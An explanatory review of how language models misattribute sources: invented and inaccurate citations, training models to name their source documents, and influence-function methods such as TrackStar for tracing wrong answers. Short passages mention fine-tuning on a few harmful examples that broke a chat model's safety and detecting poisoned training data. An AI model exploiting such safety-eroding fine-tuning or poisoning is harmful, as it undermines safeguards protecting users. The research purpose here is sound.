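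Newer models may also cite more. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared open models from 2025 with their 2026 successors, all without internet access. The newer model in every pair invented more references per response, even where the share of references that were invented did not rise. *ResearchMath-14K* conjectures that developers now train models with search tools and reward them for citing what they find, and that the models keep citing sources when they don't have those tools.

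### Real papers, wrong contents

As models invent fewer papers, errors about real papers make up a larger share of the problem. Of the references that Topaz and colleagues could match to a real paper and its identifier, 97.1% named the correct journal, but only 51.7% had a correct author list. Typically the model gave the correct first author and invented the others. Claude Opus 4.6 did best overall, but its references were correct in every detail in only 54.6% of responses. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the papers supported the passages.

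In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) checked whether the cited works supported the models' claims, which *HALoGEN* had not done. They asked models research questions over several turns, required citations, and used a program to retrieve the full text of the cited works and compare it with each claim. Without web search, 28.1% of the claims by GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had a faulty reference, and 75.3% had a faulty reference, unsupported content or both. The difference, 47.2%, is the share of claims with a sound reference that did not support them, which is about two thirds of all claims with a sound reference. The same calculation gives nearly three quarters for Claude Opus 4.5. Web search cut faulty references to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and 7.0% for Opus 4.5, but about half of GPT-5.2's claims with sound references, and a quarter of Opus 4.5's, still lacked support.

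The program agreed with human judges on support 87.9% of the time, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the gap is far too large for the disagreements to explain. Fan and colleagues suggest that titles recur across the web, while a paper's details often appear only in its full text. A model can therefore learn that a paper exists, and roughly what it is about, without learning its findings.

This may also explain when models decline to answer. In a separate test with short questions, models declined more often when asked about fictitious artworks and papers than about real but obscure ones, where they tended to guess. The researchers attribute this to obscure works leaving enough trace in the training data to make a guess worthwhile, but not enough to make it correct. If so, models may be most likely to give a wrong answer with a real and relevant reference on subjects they have only partly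 learned, which are also the subjects on which readers are least able to spot the mistake.

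## Models trained to name the documents they learned from

Two research teams have tried to teach models which document a fact came from, something ordinary training doesn't do. They added an identifier to every training document, then trained the model to produce that identifier along with its answer. With both methods, the models often name the right document when their answer is right. Neither team reports how often the models name the right document when their answer is wrong, although some of the results limit how high or low that figure could be.

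### Source-aware training

Khalifa and colleagues took TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion weights already trained on ordinary text, and continued its training on BioCite's 100,000 synthetic documents. When each document's identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end, the model rarely named the right document for a single fact. The team suggest that the model had attached the identifier to the document as a whole. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better, but added about 80% to the training text. Putting the identifier only at the end also worked if the model, after answering, recited the rest of the document before naming it. The team also had to keep documents apart during training, because when several were packed into one sequence, as is usually done to save time, the model attached identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents.

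The next stage was instruction tuning, in which a model learns from worked examples how to respond to requests. The team split the corpus in half and drew all the examples from one half. Each example has a question, the correct answer and the identifier of the document that states it. Training adjusts the weights to make this product as large as possible across the examples:

P(answer | question) × P(identifier | answer, question)

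The first factor is the probability of the correct answer given the question. The second is the probability of the correct identifier given the question and the answer. When tested, the model also writes the answer first. The program then adds a marker that opens an identifier, and the model completes the identifier.

The main test used 20,000 questions about the other half of the corpus. The model had been trained on those documents, with their identifiers, but not trained to answer questions about them. When the identifier came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly. Its Hits@1 over those correct answers was 47.3%, so about 42% of all the questions received both a right answer and a right identifier. Hits@1 here excludes the 11.2% of questions, about 2,240, that the model answered wrongly.

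Every answer in the training examples was correct, so the training does not show the model which document identifier to give after a wrong answer. If the model wrongly says that Lora Johnston works at Campari Group, it must then choose an identifier for a pairing of question and answer unlike any in its training. It will produce one, but the training objective does not specify which.

### From invented biographies to real documents

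Each fact in BioCite takes up one short sentence, but in real documents facts are spread over paragraphs and worded in many ways. Huang and colleagues studied this harder case in *CitePretrain*, using a corpus of about 390 million tokens. It combines Wikipedia articles, web pages, scientific papers and RepliQA, a set of fictional documents too recent to have been in the models' earlier training. They used the documents' titles as identifiers and had a language model rewrite clashing titles until each was unique.

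The study compared two ways of teaching the model the titles. Passive indexing puts the title after every 768 tokens of a document and leaves the model to learn the association. Active indexing adds practice material written by other language models. Forward examples are questions about a person, place or idea in a named document, which train the model to go from title to fact. Backward examples combine related passages from two to four documents into one question and answer, with a title after each claim, to train the model to go from fact to title. The extra material was about seven times the size of the original corpus. In both versions, a short round of instruction tuning then taught the model to answer questions with citations.

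The results for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, were:

| Test | Answer score, passive | Answer score, active | Citation precision, passive | Citation precision, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA (Wikipedia, long answers) | 21.5 | 27.6 | 24.1% | 30.9% |
| ELI5 (web pages, long answers) | 14.5 | 17.6 | 8.9% | 29.3% |
| SciQAG (scientific papers, short answers) | 65.7 | 66.6 | 2.4% | 32.6% |
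| RepliQA (fictional documents, short answers) | 24.8 | 31.9 | 2.4% | 24.4% |

RepliQA is the cleanest test, because the model could not have learned its facts or titles anywhere else. Backward examples alone raised precision to 21.6%, and forward examples alone to 12.6%. Attaching the title to every fact had worked on BioCite but reached only 2.5% on RepliQA. Larger models generally did better with active indexing, and the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen, for example, reached 30.8%.

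OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which had no such training, scored 93.0 for its answers on SciQAG and 0.0 for its citations. A model can therefore answer very well without being able to name the papers that contain the answers. But the comparison with the trained models is uneven, because GPT-4.1 was given only three examples of the task and could write any title, whereas the other models had been trained on the corpus's titles and could produce only real ones. On ASQA, where the titles are mostly the names of well-known people and things, GPT-4.1's citation precision was 23.0%.

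Unlike the BioCite score, the RepliQA score covers every answer, right or wrong. The actively indexed model answered 31.9% of questions correctly, so more than two thirds of the answers behind its 24.4% score were wrong. The published score doesn't show how the correct citations were divided between right and wrong answers.

### What the identifier might follow

Each BioCite fact appears in only one document, so any procedure that finds a document stating a right answer will also find the document the answer came from, even if the procedure is unrelated to how the model produced the answer. Wrong answers are more informative because different explanations of how the model chooses an identifier predict different citations for them.

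One hypothesis is that the identifier depends on the question, because the model has learned which document goes with which subject and would name that document whatever it answered. A second is that the identifier depends on the answer's text, so the model names a document associated with the words it has just written. The third is that the identifier depends on the evidence, so the stored information that produced the answer also determines the identifier.

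The constructed example of Lora Johnston, whose document also mentions Kyle Goodwin's job at Campari Group, shows what each predicts. Suppose the model gives one of these wrong answers:

| Wrong answer and its origin | If the identifier follows the question | If it follows the answer's text | If it follows the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Campari Group", from mixing up two people in Johnston's document | Johnston's document | Probably Johnston's document, which contains both her name and the company's | Johnston's document |
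| "Oracle", from another document that states the error | Johnston's document | The other document | The other document |
| "Oracle", as a guess | Johnston's document | A document that mentions Oracle | No document |

All three hypotheses predict the same citation for the mix-up, so a researcher who saw a model cite the document it had garbled could call that citation faithful but could not conclude that the model's citations generally follow the evidence. The hypotheses make three different predictions only for the guess.

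### The gold answer and the model's own answer

The closest published evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who varied the answer while keeping the question the same. They asked models trained only on RepliQA to name the document that went with a question and an answer. The actively indexed model ranked the right document first 66.4% of the time when given the gold answer (the one recorded as correct) and 54.2% of the time when given its own answer.

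If only the question mattered, the two figures would be equal, so the strict version of the question hypothesis is wrong. A weaker version, that the model relies mostly on the question, may still be true, because the model found the right document more than half the time from its own answers, some of which were certainly wrong.

The other two hypotheses both predict this gap, so it can't distinguish between them. If the identifier follows the text, a correct answer leads to the gold document, which contains similar words, and a wrong answer leads elsewhere. If it follows the evidence, the model should name the gold document less often for wrong answers, because some of them came from another document or from none. A gold-document test would therefore penalize a model that correctly named the source of its error as much as one that merely matched words.

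It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from wrong answers, because the paper does not separate the model's wrong answers from its right ones. If half the answers were wrong and they accounted for the whole drop of 12.2 percentage points, the drop among them would be about 24 points. Answers that matched the gold answer word for word could not have contributed to the gap, because a language model of this kind calculates the same probabilities from the same text, regardless of who wrote it. But some of the differently worded answers that produced the gap may have been correct but shorter, giving the model less text to use in identifying the source.

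Supplying a wrong answer that the model would not have given itself would be more informative. If the identifier then switched to a document containing the supplied words, it would depend on the text, since nothing the model had learned about the question had produced that answer. If the identifier stayed the same, that would count against the text hypothesis, but it would still be hard to tell whether the identifier depended on the question or on the evidence.

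### Right documents beside wrong answers

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives a minimum rate of right citations among wrong answers, although the paper doesn't calculate it. Huang and colleagues tested a 1-billion-weight Llama model on the TriviaQA trivia questions after teaching it only the answer format. Its citations named the right Wikipedia article 59.6% of the time, but only 34.7% of its answers were right. Assuming one citation per answer, at least 24.9% of the questions must have received a wrong answer with a right citation, even if every right answer also had a right citation. This is at least 38% of the wrong answers. The true figure could be somewhat lower, because the test required an exact match and may have rejected some correct answers that were worded differently.

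The team suggest that the model could often guess the title without knowing the answer, because Wikipedia articles are about predictable subjects. This fits the question hypothesis, since guessing a title from the question requires no memory of what the article says.

On RepliQA, right citations seem to be much rarer when the answer is wrong. The team's best 7-billion-weight model on that test cited the gold document but answered wrongly in 6.2% of examples. The paper does not give that model's accuracy, but it reports a citation precision of 46.7% for a model trained on RepliQA alone. If they are the same model, both the citation and the answer were right in about 40.5% of examples. If half the answers were right, the model would have cited the gold document for 81% of its right answers and 12% of its wrong ones. The two rates would be equal only if about 87% of the answers were right, which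 is very unlikely given that 31.9% were right in the main experiment.

When a model's answer is wrong, a low rate of correct citations isn't necessarily a failure, because citing the gold document for a guess would be a false attribution. The difference in citation accuracy between right and wrong answers doesn't favour the evidence hypothesis either, because a model that has learned a document poorly is likely to get both its facts and its title wrong, however it produces citations.

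Wrongly cited documents often match the subject of the question. Asked when Copenhagen's basketball season ended in 2023, one model gave the right date but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen" instead of the RepliQA document about intramural sports. Asked about Boston's digital divide, it made a claim about subsidized smartphones and cited a document on smart-city technology that did not contain the claim. Huang and colleagues call the Boston error a "title lure" because the document's title fits the subject but its text lacks the evidence.

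### Checks for shortcuts

Such errors could mean that the models never learned which document states which fact and simply guess identifiers from the wording of the question, a possibility both teams tested.

BioCite's identifiers contain pieces of surnames, so a model might pick any identifier that matches the surname in the question. Khalifa and colleagues took 352,000 pairs of questions about people with the same surname and compared the ten most probable identifiers for each question. The average Jaccard overlap, which is the number of identifiers on both lists divided by the number on either, was 0.08, or one or two shared identifiers between two lists of ten.

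This shows that the model does not give the same list for everyone called West, but it is a weak test. BioCite uses 557 surnames, and a document mentions three people on average, so a given surname occurs in roughly 540 documents. Picking ten of those at random for each question would give even less overlap. The surname clearly narrows the choice, since five of the six leading identifiers in the paper's two sample questions, about Adelyn West and Alissa West, contain "wes".

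Other results are more convincing. A random choice among 540 documents would be right about 0.2% of the time, far below 47.3%. Hits@1 was still 39.8% when the team replaced the surname codes with random eight-digit numbers, which share nothing with the question.

Huang and colleagues measured how well a title's wording identifies the right document. For each RepliQA question, they ranked all 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to the question and its answer. The right title came 208th on average, so choosing the most similar title would seldom work. The model's citation precision was 55.9% where the right title ranked near the top, and still about 40% in the two hardest groups, where the right title ranked 60th and 761st on average. The wording of titles helps, but the model must also have learned which titles go with which contents.

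Neither check shows whether the question or the answer prompts the model to recall the link. The question "Where does Lora Johnston work?" names both the person and the kind of fact, which is enough to identify one document in BioCite. A model that had learned this link could cite the right document before answering, and could still cite it after a wrong answer.

### A real document every time

Both teams restrict the model to identifiers that exist. As the model writes an identifier, the program gives a probability of zero to any piece of text that could not continue a real one. Khalifa and colleagues combine this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial identifiers at each step, to produce a ranked list of real documents.

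Restricted decoding eliminates the invented sources that ordinary models produce, but it still returns the top-ranked document even when that document's probability is very low. Suppose the best real identifier has a probability of 90% for one answer and 0.1% for another, where the rest is spread over thousands of alternatives. The program cites one real document in both cases, and the two citations look alike to the reader.

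In the BioCite test, the program begins an identifier after every answer, even a guess, so the false-attribution rate is necessarily 100%. Restricting identifiers to real documents also makes false attributions harder to detect. A reader who looks up an invented title discovers at once that something is wrong, but has to read a real document on a related subject to rule it out.

A "no source" identifier, or a minimum probability below which the program cites nothing, could in principle solve this. The model would probably also need practice with answers that have no source, which the published training data leave out. Huang and colleagues deliberately removed them by having GPT-4o write a supporting document whenever a claim in the ELI5 training set had no supporting web page. This added 7,593 synthetic documents to the corpus. It kept the model from learning to cite documents that don't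 support its claims, but it also kept the model from learning when to leave a claim uncited.

Models free to omit citations may not do much better. When Abbas and colleagues gave models passages to cite, the four larger models attached a citation to between 89% and 100% of the claims they made from memory.

### Is a built-in citation more faithful?

Khalifa and colleagues argue that a model's own citations are more faithful than those from a separate search, because the mechanism that produces them is part of the model. Huang and colleagues go further and say that when a model reproduces a document's identifier, this is evidence that the fact came from that document and that the document supports it.

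Source-aware training, unlike a text search, stores a fact and its document's identifier in the same weights, often in the same training step. It also raised answer accuracy on BioCite from 80.9% without identifiers to 88.8% with them. Khalifa and colleagues conjecture that the identifiers tie the model's answers more closely to its training documents.

The main objection is that the citation may be a lookup made after answering. In the training objective, the probability of the answer does not depend on the identifier. Khalifa and colleagues, explaining how their task differs from document search, describe the goal as naming "a document containing the already generated answer", which very nearly describes a lookup. The model also learns to do lookups from its training data. On BioCite, the identifier follows a finished sentence that the model is reading, and in *CitePretrain*'s backward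 examples another model wrote the answer. Training never rewards the model for naming what led it to an answer of its own.

Naming a source after answering doesn't make the attribution unfaithful, since an honest report of a source also comes after the answer. Afendulev and colleagues found that when a model is given documents in its prompt, its report about its source can depend on the internal state left over from answering. If recalling a training document leaves a similar trace, an identifier produced afterwards could draw on it. But picking out one training document among thousands is far harder than telling a document in the prompt from everything else the model knows, and nobody has shown that the same mechanism would work.

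Better evidence for the objection comes from how answers and citations respond to changes in training. When Khalifa and colleagues switched from surname codes to random numbers, answer accuracy rose from 88.8% to 95.9% while Hits@1 fell from 47.3% to 39.8%. Part of the fall may reflect the extra questions that then counted towards Hits@1. Copying facts into additional documents improved the answers but not the citations, which improved only when the team repeated whole documents with their sentences reordered.

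Huang and colleagues found a similar split with passive indexing. With more rounds of training, the share of documents that the model could identify from their full text rose from 27.0% to 74.6%, but the share it identified from only a question and its own answer fell slightly, from 7.8% to 6.0%.

Recalling a fact and naming its source seem to be separate associations that happen to lead to the same document when the answer is right. If naming the source were part of recalling the fact, the two abilities should improve together. If they are separate, the citation would be useful for checking right answers, but there would be little reason to trust it to show where a wrong answer came from.

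### Dataset tags in 2026

Later work does not appear to have scored wrong answers separately either. *Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) lists models that preserve the link between their output and its training source as something researchers still need to build. In the closest attempt, *DebugLM* (2026), Mo, Liu and colleagues trained models to name the dataset behind an answer instead of the document. A special marker before the question makes the model add a tag after its answer.

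The researchers trained two models, each with about 8 billion weights, on five datasets. These included medical questions, facts about invented authors, and WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and computer security. On questions held back from training, the models tagged the right dataset about 96% of the time on average.

The tags were often right when the answers were wrong. On WMDP, the Llama-based model tagged every question correctly but answered only 68.31% correctly. The team measured answers in a separate run without tags, so nearly a third of the questions had a correct tag in one run and a wrong answer in the other. On questions built from the QuoteSum dataset that required combining two sources, tagging succeeded 99.6% of the time and the answers were right 30.06% of the time. That tagging score is generous because it required only that both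 correct tags appear somewhere among ten sampled responses and did not penalize incorrect tags, so it measures recall but not precision.

The most likely explanation is that the model chooses its tags based on the question. Mo and colleagues rewrote questions from two of the datasets so that the model had to answer with a single letter, and the tags remained accurate. They take this as proof that the model has learned where its knowledge came from. But a single letter contains almost no information about which dataset an answer belongs to, so the model was probably relying on the question, which contains a great deal. The same models can also refuse questions from a chosen dataset. They refused nearly all of those questions and almost none from the other datasets, so they must be able to recognize the dataset before writing an answer.

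A correct tag also does not show that the answer depended on the dataset. The Qwen-based model scored 77.10% on WMDP before this training and 78.19% after it. Most of its right answers therefore probably came from earlier knowledge, yet it attached the WMDP tag to every one. If it would have given the same answer without WMDP, the tag was a false attribution, even though the benchmark counts it as correct.

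## Calculating which training documents influenced a wrong answer

An answer depends on a training document if the model would have answered differently without that document in its training data. Influence calculations use the model's weights to estimate this difference. The calculation works the same way for right and wrong answers because all it needs from the answer is the wording. Researchers disagree about how far to trust the estimates.

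### From a gradient to an influence score

Measuring each passage's influence by retraining the model without it would take 365 million training runs for a corpus of 365 million passages, and even one run is expensive. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating each passage's effect from the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and deep-learning researchers began using them in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied them to language models with up to 52 billion weights.

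The calculation starts from the loss, which is high when the model gives a text a low probability. For an answer with probability p, the loss is −log p, which is 0 if p is 100% and about 2.3 if p is 10%. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves the weights the opposite way, so a document's gradient with its signs reversed shows how that document pushes the weights.

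A document made an answer more probable if its push on the model's weights is similar to the push that would favour the answer. The dot product measures this similarity by multiplying the two pushes on each weight and adding up the results. It is positive if the pushes mostly agree, negative if they mostly conflict, and zero if they act on different weights.

The dot product ignores the rest of the training data. If one document disappeared, a weight that thousands of other documents hold in place would barely move, while a weight that few others use could move a long way. The Hessian, a table of second derivatives, captures this by recording how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the pushes on weights that are firmly held:

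influence = (gradient for the answer) × (inverse Hessian) × (gradient for the document)

For a model with 8 billion weights, the Hessian has 64 billion billion entries. Nobody can store or invert a matrix that large, so influence methods differ mainly in how they approximate the Hessian.

### A model with two weights

Suppose a model had only two weights. Raising the first makes "Campari Group" more probable after anyone's name, and raising the second makes it more probable only after Lora Johnston's. The model has wrongly answered that she works at Campari Group, and a push of (1, 1) to the weights would favour this answer. Training on Document A, a long page about the company that never mentions her, pushes the weights by (4, 0). Training on Document B, bro-goo-aus-joh, which mentions both her and the company, pushes them by (1, 2). Many other documents depend on the first weight, so the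 loss has a curvature of 4 in that direction and 1 in the other.

| Score | Document A | Document B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 4 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 4 | 1 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 3 |
| With the Hessian correction | 4 ÷ 4 + 0 ÷ 1 = 1 | 1 ÷ 4 + 2 ÷ 1 = 2.25 |
| With correction and normalisation | 0.45 | 0.98 |

The plain dot product ranks the general page first because its push is large. The Hessian correction ranks bro-goo-aus-joh first, because removing the general page would barely change the first weight while the rest of the corpus constrained it. Normalisation then divides each score by the lengths of the two corrected pushes, so only their directions affect the result.

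In this example, the corrected scores estimate how much the loss on the answer would rise if someone removed the document and retrained the model. This interpretation assumes the training loss is shaped like a simple bowl and training has reached the bottom. Neither is usually true of a large model, which is the source of much of the dispute about influence functions.

### How TrackStar works

Akyürek and colleagues, who introduced fact tracing as a task in 2022, found influence functions too expensive for it. TracIn, the method they used instead, adds up dot products from several stages of training without a Hessian. TrackStar, from Chang and colleagues, corrects the gradients before comparing them. It first converts every passage and every answer, here written z, into a compact list of numbers:

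G(z) = R^(−1/2) × P × (gradient of the loss on z ÷ √V)

The influence score is the cosine of the angle between G(passage) and G(answer), which is the normalised score from the toy example.

The gradient for a passage covers all its words, while the gradient for an answer leaves out the question. V estimates the typical squared gradient of each weight, a figure the training program already keeps. Dividing each gradient by the square root of V prevents a few weights with very large gradients from dominating. P is a random projection that compresses each gradient from billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving the dot products. Even after this compression, the index for 365 million passages takes up 87 terabytes.

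The program estimates R, a stand-in for the Hessian, from how the compressed gradients vary together. TrackStar mixes an estimate from the training passages with one from the test questions, which reduces the weight of features that all the questions share, such as the phrase "is located in the following country". Without this step, many of the top-ranked passages resembled only the question's template.

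The test used 5,415 factual questions and the C4 corpus, a large collection of web pages. Recall@10 here means the share of facts with a supporting passage in the top ten, and the tail-patch gain is a test of dependence.

| Method | Recall@10 | Tail-patch gain |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword search) | 0.845 | 0.83% |
| Gecko (search by similarity of meaning) | 0.826 | 0.54% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.015 | 0.04% |
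| Gradient cosine (adds normalisation) | 0.393 | 1.95% |
| TrackStar (adds R) | 0.515 | 2.11% |

Normalisation makes by far the largest difference among the gradient methods. Without it, long and irrelevant passages often rank highest because their gradients are large.

Methods that do well on small tests can fail almost completely on much larger ones. TRAK, an earlier method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.401 when Chang and colleagues gave it 300 distractors per fact, but only 0.001 when it had to search 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences.

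### One training step as a test of dependence

The tail-patch gain is the average rise in an answer's probability after one extra training step on each of the top ten passages retrieved for it. TrackStar's passages produce a larger gain than BM25's, although BM25 finds more passages that state the fact.

The Wikipedia experiment showed the same split without relying on a search engine. Sentences already labelled as stating the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%. The gap may narrow in better models, since TrackStar found more supporting passages for models that were larger and trained for longer.

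The comparison somewhat favors gradient methods. A dot product of gradients estimates the effect of one training step on the finished model, so TrackStar is predicting something very close to what the test measures. The test also trains the model on the passage again instead of removing it from the training data. If the model learned a fact from a passage early in training, it may learn nothing more from seeing it again, and the passage would then score poorly even if the answer depended on it.

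Some evidence supports the tail-patch shortcut. *LoRIF* (2026) compared tail-patch gains with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which is the correlation between a method's predictions and the outputs of models retrained on random parts of the data. The two measures rose together for every method except one that compares the model's internal representations of texts. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) also checked the tail-patch score against full retraining and concluded that it is meaningful. These checks support using the score to compare methods, but they don't establish that any particular high-scoring passage was needed for the answer.

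### What influenced 1,592 wrong answers

The 8-billion-weight model got 1,592 of the 5,415 questions wrong. For each of these, Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to retrieve ten proponents, which are passages it identified as having pushed the model towards its own wrong answer instead of the correct one. They sorted the proponents by whether each stated the answer, mentioned both the subject and the answer without stating the connection, mentioned only one of them, or mentioned neither. An entailment model identified the first group, and simple text matching sorted the rest.

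For 28.5% of the wrong answers, or about 454, at least one proponent stated the answer. These passages made up only 7.1% of all proponents, an average of about two and a half of the ten proponents for each answer that had any.

Many of those answers weren't really wrong. The model gave Ricky Gervais's occupation as actor where the answer key listed "comedian", and he is both. It placed Victoria Park in the United Kingdom instead of Australia, and both countries have one. One question asked only which country "City" is in. The key listed Finland, the model answered the United States, and the top proponent was about Many, a town in Louisiana.

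Partial matches, such as passages containing only the answer or part of the subject's name, made up a much larger share of the proponents. Chang and colleagues take this to mean that the model often guesses from partial information when it is wrong, for example by inferring a nationality from a first name. When asked what language "Présent" is in, the model answered English instead of French. One proponent was a web page that repeatedly displayed a notice listing English among the languages an entry was available in. The page had nothing to do with Présent, but it could well have strengthened the link between "language" and "English".

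### How well the evidence supports guessing

Guessing is a plausible explanation for many of these errors, but partial matches are weak evidence for it because they are also common when TrackStar traces correct answers. For moderately common facts, close to 40% of the proponents of the correct answer stated it, and about another 40% at least partly matched one of the names. A far smaller share of proponents stated the answer when it was wrong, but that would be true even if the model used its sources in the same way for both, because fewer web pages state any particular falsehood.

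Partial matches would also appear if the model had garbled a correct source. In the constructed example, bro-goo-aus-joh would count as mentioning both Lora Johnston and Campari Group without saying that she works there. A page that gave only her real employer would count as mentioning only the subject. Chang and colleagues do not report how many proponents of a wrong answer state the correct fact. A high number would suggest garbling.

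The entailment model's mistakes make the 7.1% uncertain too. People checked 100 passages that it had marked as stating a fact and 100 that it had marked as not doing so. It was wrong about 13% of the first group and 11% of the second. The second error rate matters more here because it applies to nearly all the proponents. If both rates held for the wrong answers, the true share of supporting passages would be:

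0.87 × 7.1% + 0.11 × 92.9% = 16.4%

This is more than twice the published share. If the missed passages were spread randomly across answers, over two thirds of the answers with no marked passage would have at least one supporting passage. The missed passages probably cluster around certain questions, and over half of the entailment model's mistakes were borderline cases where a passage implied a fact without quite stating it. Still, the true share of wrong answers with a supporting passage could be well above 28.5%.

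The answer key causes a further problem. Chang and colleagues checked 1,593 wrong answers by hand (one more than in the main analysis) for a public collection of retrieved passages. They removed questions that were clearly ambiguous and answers that didn't fit the question's template, which left 966, but did not recalculate the percentages for this smaller set. The share of these answers with a supporting passage could be anywhere from zero, if all the roughly 454 such answers were removed, to 47%, if all of them stayed.

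The team's choice of questions also makes the errors unusual. The team sorted facts into six groups by how often they appear in C4 and kept at most 100 facts per group that all three of its models got wrong. So at most 600 of the 1,592 errors are on questions that all three models got wrong, and at least 992 (62%) are on questions that a smaller model answered correctly. Some of these questions may have several acceptable answers, and the smaller model may have happened to give the one in the answer key. The sample probably has too few errors about facts that the models had barely learned, where guessing seems most likely.

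No one tested whether the proponents affected the wrong answers, either. An appendix splits the tail-patch results by whether the model was right, but those results measure changes in the probability of the correct answer. In the Wikipedia experiment, TrackStar's passages raised that probability by 0.69% for facts the model had got right and by 1.42% for facts it had got wrong. The second figure is higher because an answer with a low probability has more room to rise, and BM25's passages showed the same pattern.

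The missing test would take little compute by the standards of this research. A researcher could train the model for one step on each proponent of a wrong answer, then compare how much the probabilities of the wrong and correct answers change. In the constructed example, a passage that raises the probabilities of "Campari Group" and "Microsoft Teams" equally may only have taught the model to name a company. A passage that raises only the probability of "Campari Group" is a much better candidate for the source of the error.

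### The case against influence estimates

The best-known objection to influence functions comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*. In one test, they further trained Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight chat model, on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. Harmful prompts then succeeded about 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% after training on harmless examples alone, so the behaviour depended on the harmful examples as a group. Yet the best of three influence methods ranked a harmful example first only 7.3% of the time. Comparing the model's internal representations of the texts did so 97.7% of the time. When half the examples were harmful, all three influence methods scored above 90%, so they failed when the responsible documents were rare, and the documents responsible for an error in a web corpus are far rarer still.

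Li and colleagues give three explanations. One is damping. The Hessian of a large model usually has no stable inverse, so programs add a constant to every curvature. If the constant is much larger than the curvatures, it almost cancels the correction. In the two-weight example, adding 100 turns the curvatures of 4 and 1 into 104 and 101, and the general page about Campari Group ranks first again.

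The second explanation is that the formula assumes training ends at a clear minimum, which rarely happens. The third is that influence functions measure changes in the weights, which need not correspond to changes in behaviour. In the paper's experiments, harmful and harmless training moved the weights about equally far, but only the harmful training made the model much less safe. This third explanation is the weakest, because the influence formula also uses the gradient for the answer, so two weight changes of equal size can receive very different scores if their directions differ.

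The methods in that study are also among those that need less computation. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compared five ways of handling the Hessian in controlled experiments and found that the more accurate ones predicted the results of retraining better. The full Hessian did best or nearly so, and K-FAC, a common approximation that works layer by layer, did worst. This suggests that poor approximations cause part of the failure, but it doesn't help much with large language models, because their full Hessian is impractical to compute.

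### What the estimates are estimates of

Other researchers argue that influence functions measure something slightly different from what their critics test. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) summarises earlier work showing that, in practice, the calculations can track a "proximal" response instead of the effect of retraining without a document. Roughly, this response is how the finished model would change if it had to fit that document less well while staying close to its current weights and predictions. This may be useful for correcting a model, but faithful attribution requires knowing what the model would have answered if it had never seen the document.

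Two training runs on identical data give different models, because the initial weights and the order of the documents differ. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes measuring how a document changes the distribution of models that training might produce. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate this change even when the loss isn't convex. This partly answers the objection about training that never reaches a minimum.

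Randomness matters particularly for wrong answers, because a guess may differ from one run to the next. If a model retrained without bro-goo-aus-joh answers "Oracle" instead of "Campari Group", the document may have caused the original error, or the second model may have guessed differently. Only repeated training runs, with and without the document, can show which happened. *f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) builds this uncertainty into a statistical test that needs only one training run, and uses it to find poisoned examples that steer a model's opinions.

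The same noise affects the experiments that researchers use to judge influence methods. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, compared how much a model's outputs vary between repeated runs on the same data with how much they vary between different subsets of the data. For a small GPT-2 language model, the ratio of the two variances was 0.39, and for an image classifier it was 3.43. If λ is this ratio and a test retrains R times on each subset, then:

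measured correlation = true correlation ÷ √(1 + λ/R)

With one run per subset, a perfect method would show a correlation of 0.85 on the language model and 0.48 on the image classifier, so the published scores of some influence methods are too low. However, these tests remove many documents at once. Removing one document usually has a much smaller effect, so random variation is likely to be a far bigger problem when tracing a single error.

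### Retraining tests in 2026

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published check on TrackStar's factual results. They trained one GPT-2-type model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia with the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, removed. They also removed sentences that mentioned only one part, unless that name was very common. They checked whether influence methods could find the removed sentences.

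Removing the sentences had surprisingly little effect. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the corpus fell by 3.2 percentage points, from 20.5%, and 261 facts counted as learned by the full model but not by the model trained without the sentences. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, reached a similar conclusion by editing documents and repeating part of a model's training. The documents they found by searching for matching terms or related text did not fully explain the model's knowledge.

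For the facts that did depend on the removed sentences, at most 26% of the top ten results mentioned both parts of the fact, which is still far better than chance in a search of five million sentences. TrackStar was the best of the three influence methods on facts. Of the results examined from K-FAC, which did almost as well, 66% mentioned only one part of the fact and 19% mentioned both. Some of the 66% may be genuine influences, since the team had also removed many sentences of that kind. Others were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to normalisation, which prevents long passages from ranking too high but gives too much weight to a single name in a very short one.

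The model had learned all these facts, so partial matches can dominate the list even when the model isn't guessing. This makes them weaker evidence of guessing in the 1,592 wrong answers.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that influence methods may overlook the documents that state an answer when many documents state it. They taught a 4-billion-weight model invented facts, so that only their documents could be the source, and varied how many documents stated each fact. The share of true sources that TRAK found fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50. For EK-FAC, a refinement of K-FAC, it fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's score nearly to zero.

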